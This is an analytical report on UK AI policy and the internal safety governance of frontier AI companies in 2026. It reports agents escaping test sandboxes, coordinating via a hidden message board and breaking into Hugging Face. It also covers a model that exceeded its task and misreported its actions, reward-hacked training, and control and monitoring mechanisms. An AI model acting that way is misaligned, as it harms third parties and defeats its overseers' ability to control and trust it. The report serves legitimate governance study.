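During the first half of 2026, ministers mostly talked about growth and adoption. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026) praised Britain's "pragmatic approach on regulation" for sparing businesses unnecessary red tape, and in the same passage named UK AISI's expertise as one of the country's advantages. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs in May that the government was relying on the institute, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Under this approach, a medical regulator can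 oversee an AI system that a hospital uses, but nobody licenses the company that built the underlying model. The AI legislation that Kendall promised in June, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, was for an AI Growth Lab to help companies test and adopt AI products.

Burnham became prime minister in July. His government's AI update of 7 September again listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, citing the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" to turn off a model in an emergency.

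The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the steps leading to it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, and also cites UK AISI's research on models that cheat in tests. The bill was due for debate on 13 November, but bills introduced by individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

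Ministers began to treat AI as more urgent. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, and First Secretary Louise Haigh told trade unionists on 15 September that the government "must heed the warnings" of people developing the technology, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*. Her speech came days after one Anthropic researcher resigned and another publicly estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Public warnings from company staff may therefore have influenced ministers at least as much as UK AISI's tests did.

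In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He said the government would use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to improve the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply to the victims of an incident but not to AI companies.

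On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI but no frontier AI bill. He also promised an amendment to the cyber bill, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover public services.

The government's main argument for this course is that the danger crosses borders, so Britain cannot deal with it alone. This is reasonable, because the leading developers are mostly American and a British law could not stop them from training a model in California. But Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactics, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A company might respond by keeping its models out of Britain, as Anthropic did for other reasons with Mythos 5.1. Ministers would have to weigh that loss against the benefits of a law.

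The missing bill is poor evidence that ministers ignored UK AISI, because the institute's role has been more to supply evidence than to propose laws. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was "not intended to make policy recommendations". According to UA.News, the November letter to Burnham warned that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful systems. The warning strengthens the case for some constraint on developers but leaves ministers to choose between a law, a treaty and voluntary standards.

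Burnham chose to seek an international agreement first, but the weak point of that plan is its timetable. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he wants the G20 to agree a compact during Britain's presidency but acknowledged that the world had to move before the leaders' summit in November 2027. Until other countries agree, developers' cooperation with British testers remains voluntary.

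### The October paper on best practice

UK AISI came closer to telling companies what to do in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech. The paper sets out the problems developers face, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute plans to work with industry on them.

By the end of November, seven weeks after the paper was published, no developer was publicly known to have adopted its proposals. The government took up the broader idea of common standards. In October Britain and Canada agreed to work on AI security standards that both could recognise. Burnham then asked companies to help UK AISI develop new standards, and said the institute would publish details of proposed international ones before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His announcement did not mention the October paper,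 and officials may have planned the standards before the paper was published.

Companies may readily endorse such standards, since many already test their models and publish the results. Their response will be better evidence of UK AISI's influence if a standard includes a practice they have not yet adopted, such as ensuring that outside testers can verify the final safeguards, which UK AISI could not do for GPT-5.5.

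## Inside AI companies, who gives the advice and who can overrule it?

A company's own staff can test a model before any outside body sees it, and can recommend changes while it is still in training. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the staff's findings and makes a recommendation. The chief executive then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a safety officer shared in the decision, and Google DeepMind has review councils. Meta and xAI have published little about who advises and who decides.

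### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

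A release goes through up to six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, which suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.
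3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
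6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The advisory group considers both the test scores and how sound the tests were, so it can conclude that a model is below the threshold despite an alarming score, or above it despite a reassuring one. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear.

It is less certain who now does the testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Evaluators who work beside engineers may get faults fixed sooner, but somebody still has to combine their findings. A model that can hack and also work alone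 for long periods may be more dangerous than either result alone suggests. The 2025 framework gives this example because such a model might get around OpenAI's own monitoring.

### Appointments, emergencies and the board

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive can therefore replace the advisers after a year and act before they have finished their work.

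The group has to give reasons for its recommendations, but Appendix B does not require the leadership to answer them. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning, with redactions where necessary, but it doesn't expressly promise to reveal that the advisory group objected. Employees, unlike the public, can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who learned that a model had been released against the group's advice could report a possible breach through the company's procedure for raising concerns.

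If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can fast-track its review of a report, and its chair should work with the leadership on an immediate response. Appendix B sets no deadline in hours or days. The leadership can also stop a dangerous release at once, without waiting for the group.

The board is the only body above the chief executive in this procedure. Its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But under Appendix B, a release does not have to wait for the committee's review, and the advisory group has no express right to take a rejected recommendation to the committee. If OpenAI releases a model on 1 May and the directors first learn of a dispute on 1 June, they can have the model withdrawn, but only after a month of use. If OpenAI has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy,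 withdrawal would achieve very little.

### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the Preparedness team to send the board of directors a monthly report that included its forecasts and any early warnings. The 2025 version still relies on forecasts, but it names no Preparedness team and requires no monthly report.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
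|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A named duty of the Preparedness team | Used in planning tests and safeguards, with no named team |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | A Capabilities Report for each covered model |
| Appointing the advisory group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What the board receives | Documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports it requires |
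| When tests take place | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside evaluations if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority than continuous attack testing |

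The loss of the monthly report mainly affects how early the directors learn of a danger. In an example from the 2023 version, the Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models, projects that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months, and asks for a fast-track review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, so OpenAI stops training the model until it has adequate protections and improves its security against theft. Under the 2025 version, staff would also start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. But nobody has a stated duty to send the directors such a projection, so they might first hear of the danger when the model was nearly ready.

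OpenAI made the changes because it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, and because it wanted to examine safeguards more thoroughly. In 2023 it had planned to measure safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a method it later called flawed. A model that refuses every question in a test may still answer one of them when a user disguises it. To address this, the Safeguards Report requires separate evidence for each protection.

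Still, outside readers had liked some of what disappeared. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the drills, the dedicated team and the clear structure for decisions. It also suggested that OpenAI's frequent testing might prove wiser than Anthropic's approach at the time, because a fairly modest increase in computing power can substantially change a model's abilities.

In 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved the subject to its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them, partly because it considered many of the problems societal. In 2023 it had defined a critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argued that society could not be expected to cope with a model at that level, and that a company should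 track risks long before they become problems. The advisory group no longer has to review a model's powers of persuasion before each release, which also affects what the chief executive hears.

### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI can relax its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions:

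- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to existing danger. Suppose that 1,000 criminals want help from AI, and that half of those who can't get it elsewhere would use OpenAI's model if its safeguards were weaker. If no other dangerous model is available, weaker safeguards would help 500 of them. If a competitor's unprotected model already helps 900, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would help 50 more. Strict safeguards also block some legitimate users. A company could reasonably decide that this is justified to stop 500 criminals but not to stop 50.

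The framework sets no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so the 50 extra criminals may or may not count. It also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor withdraws its model, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule about staying more protective than the competitor gives some defence against a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it could not push each other to keep lowering their safeguards, because each would have to remain stricter than the other, but a third company with no safeguards could lead both to lower theirs.

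Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this judgement publicly, so a competitor's release could make a recommendation more lenient without OpenAI announcing a change to its requirements.

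### The 2026 rewrite and safety cases

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to two events. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. An advisory group that receives the same low estimate can't correct this kind of error.

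OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. Staff no longer have to decide which of these models to monitor by predicting which will misbehave.

The 2025 framework was unfinished at its highest level, Critical. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level, and had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the existing framework and set out the safeguards this required. The post may have served as the missing update for that one model. No complete rewrite of the framework was publicly known by late November.

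OpenAI has published parts of its new approach separately, and the most important is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them in industries where failures can kill people. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI applied the idea to training as well as deployment. It argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

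A safety case for a training run could rest on three claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice if it tried, and staff could stop it in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evidence relevant to the first claim. The company cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A reviewer could ask whether those models are as good at escaping as the one in training, which may be stronger than all of them.

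Evidence for the third claim could come from Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job receives an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses further requests. This takes at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. A reviewer might ask how much damage a fast model could do in 35 seconds, and how long the monitor would take to notice the problem.

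Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. The team that wants to proceed therefore has to show that the work is safe, and weak evidence should count against it. Under a system of thresholds, evaluators have to find evidence of danger before extra safeguards become due, so a weak test can let a dangerous model through. The benefit of requiring a safety case depends on who approves it, because a research manager who needs the results quickly will probably accept a weaker argument than a reviewer who has no stake in the project.

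The advisory group's role is less clear in the new system than in the old one. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its post of 18 November said that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The looser wording could mean that the group sees fewer decisions. It could also reflect the larger number of reviews, since a small group of senior staff could not examine every research job.

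### A separate framework for regulators

OpenAI has a second set of rules because the law now requires one. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for decisions about the most serious risks, and the newer document refers readers to Appendix B for details of who approves a release.

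The legal framework applies to much smaller disasters, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, so regulation has brought back part of what OpenAI dropped in 2025. However, the company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

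The document also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the EU, oversee the risks there. Several officers, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, can propose changes to the rules, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of the change.

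These duties give advisers some help that Appendix B doesn't. A chief executive who overrode the advisory group would need a written justification, and the EU's AI Office could demand to see the company's documents. But the Irish directors run a subsidiary, so they might struggle to resist the parent company in a serious dispute.

### Anthropic's safety officer and trust

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's Preparedness team is its Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, establishes a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must make sure the company follows it. Under the May 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations.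 The difference may be smaller in practice, because the officer, Jared Kaplan, was one of Anthropic's founders and belonged to the leadership he was supposed to check.

Anthropic also gave its advisers a clearer way to escalate concerns. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, lists escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. The members do not approve individual releases, so their influence comes mainly from choosing who supervises the chief executive.

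In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version introduced risk reports describing the dangers of the company's models and what it is doing about them. It also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

That argument is strongest when competitors are close behind, because a pause would delay a dangerous capability by only a few weeks. It is weaker when a company has a long lead, or when a pause would encourage governments and other companies to act. Dropping the pledge also made the testers' position harder. The old policy, at least on paper, required a pause if a test result was dangerous and a safeguard was missing. Without the pledge, somebody has to persuade the leadership that pausing is worth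 the lost time and revenue.

The risk reports partly make up for this, since outsiders can compare them with what the company does. But a company can publish an alarming report and continue anyway. OpenAI's competitor clause is a more limited response to the same pressure, because it lets the company weaken particular safeguards only under stated conditions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets early-warning scores called alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the plan is then reviewed and approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

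If the councils can refuse a plan as well as approve it, they have more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Google DeepMind lists the councils only as examples, so it can choose which one examines a particular model. The councils also consist of insiders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council. No public procedure lets a council member take a dispute to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

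OpenAI drew on Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 for the criteria it uses to decide which capabilities to track. Senior managers at Meta make the company's decisions, with advice from internal and outside experts. Meta's framework describes no standing group with fixed membership and no way for an expert to appeal to the board.

xAI's risk framework of August 2025 promised to designate "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular dangers. It is not publicly known whether they can delay a release, or who hears their objections if a manager overrules them. Elon Musk's control of the company makes this more important, because few people there could resist him without a formal right to do so.

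| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who may appeal to the board | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | No express right for advisers, but the board can review and reverse decisions | Frameworks, test results and reasons for major releases |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team and other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | High-risk cases go to the board and the trust (2025 policy) | Policy, documents on each major model and, since 2026, risk reports |
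| Google DeepMind | Testing staff | Review councils approve response plans | No public procedure | Framework and reports on models |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | No public procedure | Framework and reports on some models |
| xAI | Risk owners, according to its 2025 framework | Not public | No public procedure | Framework and reports on some models |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three early policies it compared all stated an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since gone further, agreeing to give four independent evaluators access to its internal systems. This access does not give the evaluators a vote on whether a model is released.

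### Should the chief executive have the last word?

The main objection to OpenAI's structure is that the chief executive is responsible for the company's growth and also decides how much danger to accept. A delay reduces the company's sales immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. The chief executive also has the power to appoint the advisers who might recommend a delay. Advisers who want another term may hesitate to object to a popular product, even if nobody threatens them. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. A court has yet to test the allegation.

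A board's power to overrule may also be weaker than it looks. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, raised the question of whether the right people were making decisions at the company. A month before the framework appeared, OpenAI's directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to overrule him but could not make the decision last. Their successors may remember this when deciding whether to reverse a release.

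The argument for letting an executive overrule the advisers, as with elected leaders, is that somebody has to weigh the danger against matters outside the advisers' expertise and answer for the result. Giving a committee a veto can also make it unclear who is responsible, since each member can blame the others for a bad decision. If one named executive decides, directors, courts and the public know whom to hold responsible. A veto might not protect the advisers' independence either, because a company under pressure could fill the committee with people who would never use it.

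But directors can hold that executive to account only if they hear about the warnings the executive rejected. OpenAI's 2023 framework solved this problem by automatically sending the advisory group's cases to the directors, while the chief executive kept the final decision.

If a model turns out to be dangerous, the chief executive should be able to shut it down immediately, without assembling a committee. A launch is less urgent and can usually wait a few days. A company could therefore let the chief executive stop a model alone but require the board to hear the advisory group's objections before the company releases one against the group's advice. This would occasionally delay a product that turned out to be safe.

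## When have AI companies acted on their own units' warnings?

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and cancelled the release of its successor in September, both times because its staff had found problems in tests. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public in spring 2026. OpenAI's staff saw signs in May and June that its agents were getting out of their test environments, but the company did not do enough to stop them from breaking into another company's systems in July.

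### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests for such abilities. UK AISI's own tests of the model supported the company's caution. No law required Anthropic to restrict the release.

The company gave up sales to the public, but this was a smaller sacrifice than withholding the model entirely, because the chosen organisations could use it to repair their own software. One company's restraint delays the spread of a capability only until a competitor catches up, and here the delay was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards.

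### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. The company based its conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day.

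OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

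Staff then gathered firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September. If the company had waited for this evidence before acting, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

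OpenAI released Astra in early September but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company judged its new safeguards good enough for the release. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

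Staff also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to behave as its developers intend. But Astra had done worse than earlier OpenAI models in UK AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks. OpenAI had based its own test on the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, so Astra's result may not carry over to other settings.

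OpenAI did not say in its announcement who approved the release or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, although its framework gives the final decision to the chief executive. The cost of the delay is also hard to calculate, because OpenAI had not publicly announced a planned release date for Astra. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August. If Astra raised that by 5%, each month of delay would cost about $170 million. The loss would be larger if customers moved to Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly growing faster.

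### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and did not always report its actions accurately. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, these results reflect a trade-off. OpenAI wanted the model to persist with difficult tasks, but greater persistence could also lead it to take unauthorised actions.

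OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company heeding its own unit. The tests came before the decision, and the head of the unit publicly gave them as the reason. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, within weeks, so the launch would probably have gone ahead if the results had been good. Rai (2026) points out in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company also gave up a chance to show the model at its annual developer conference the next day, where it had unveiled products in earlier years.

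The sacrifice may still have been smaller than it looked. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial staff may have agreed with Jain. The company also kept releasing other models. Its *Safety* page lists a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, on 5 November. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

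### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI staff were testing the agents' hacking abilities. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. In an August technical report, OpenAI described what its staff and monitoring tools had detected before the company discovered the breach.

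| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Senior incident staff still did not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
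| 5 July | Responders investigating a crashed service found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and tightened restrictions, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | Began containing the agents and informed Hugging Face the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had about six weeks' notice from the observations in May and two weeks' from the June alert. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong.

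Part of the problem was that the warnings did not reach the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents. The responders who investigated the June alert knew about the message board, but these leaders did not know it existed when they dealt with the crash in July. They could repair the flaws the agents had used, but had no reason to ask why agents in separate tests were exchanging messages about them.

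The on-call staff's decision in June is easier to understand. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert from one can look like a sign that it is working. But the responders had found agents moving through OpenAI's internal network, which was not part of the test. That was a good reason to stop the test until someone knew more.

OpenAI's training may have made the problem worse. It rewarded some agents that completed tasks in ways staff had not intended, which can teach a model to use those methods again. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company had also underestimated the model mainly responsible and left it unmonitored.

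Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the incident, but only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work therefore provides little independent evidence about the decisions in May and June, when OpenAI had the most time to prevent the breach. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

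Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

### The training pauses of 2026

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then worked out case by case which jobs could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, but held back some smaller experiments for longer.

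OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a total. Part of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring uses extra computing power.

The company also set a rule for the most serious alerts. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June the on-call staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that continuing was safe.

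An incident soon tested the rule. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet although it was supposed to work offline. Business Today reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint. If staff treated the alert as a likely breach of a critical boundary, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI still did much better than in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before it noticed.

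OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more protections in place. It accepted the loss of research time from this second pause even though the September incident had caused far less harm than the July breach. The company had therefore become more willing to stop work because of a warning, at least while the breach was recent.

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system on records of the July incident. In this test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point when the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what the agents had done. The September incident is better evidence, because staff did not know in advance what the model would do.

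### OpenAI's forward-looking teams

OpenAI has set up several teams to prepare for more advanced AI. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, it had dissolved three of them by early 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year commitment, and said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

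OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on the effects of powerful AI and how ready the world was for it. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 to speak more independently. TweakTown's *OpenAI senior safety staffer leaves company to write unbiased warning* recounts his warning that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready. The warning is serious but harder to act on than a test result because it does not identify a model to delay or a safeguard to add.

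Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". He was already concerned before November 2023, but he saw the removal of three safety-focused board members that month as a turning point. He acknowledged that he had not seen what went on behind the scenes.

The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024, was less concerned with forecasting. Its job was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix reports that the team also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. OpenAI disbanded the team early in 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

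The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist that February. He described the job as supporting the mission by studying how the world would change. He left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), citing Wired, reports that he told staff no single incident had led to his departure and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab. This does not support the claim that he resigned because OpenAI had rejected a warning. But he was chief futurist for only about five months, which gave him little time to influence the company's plans.

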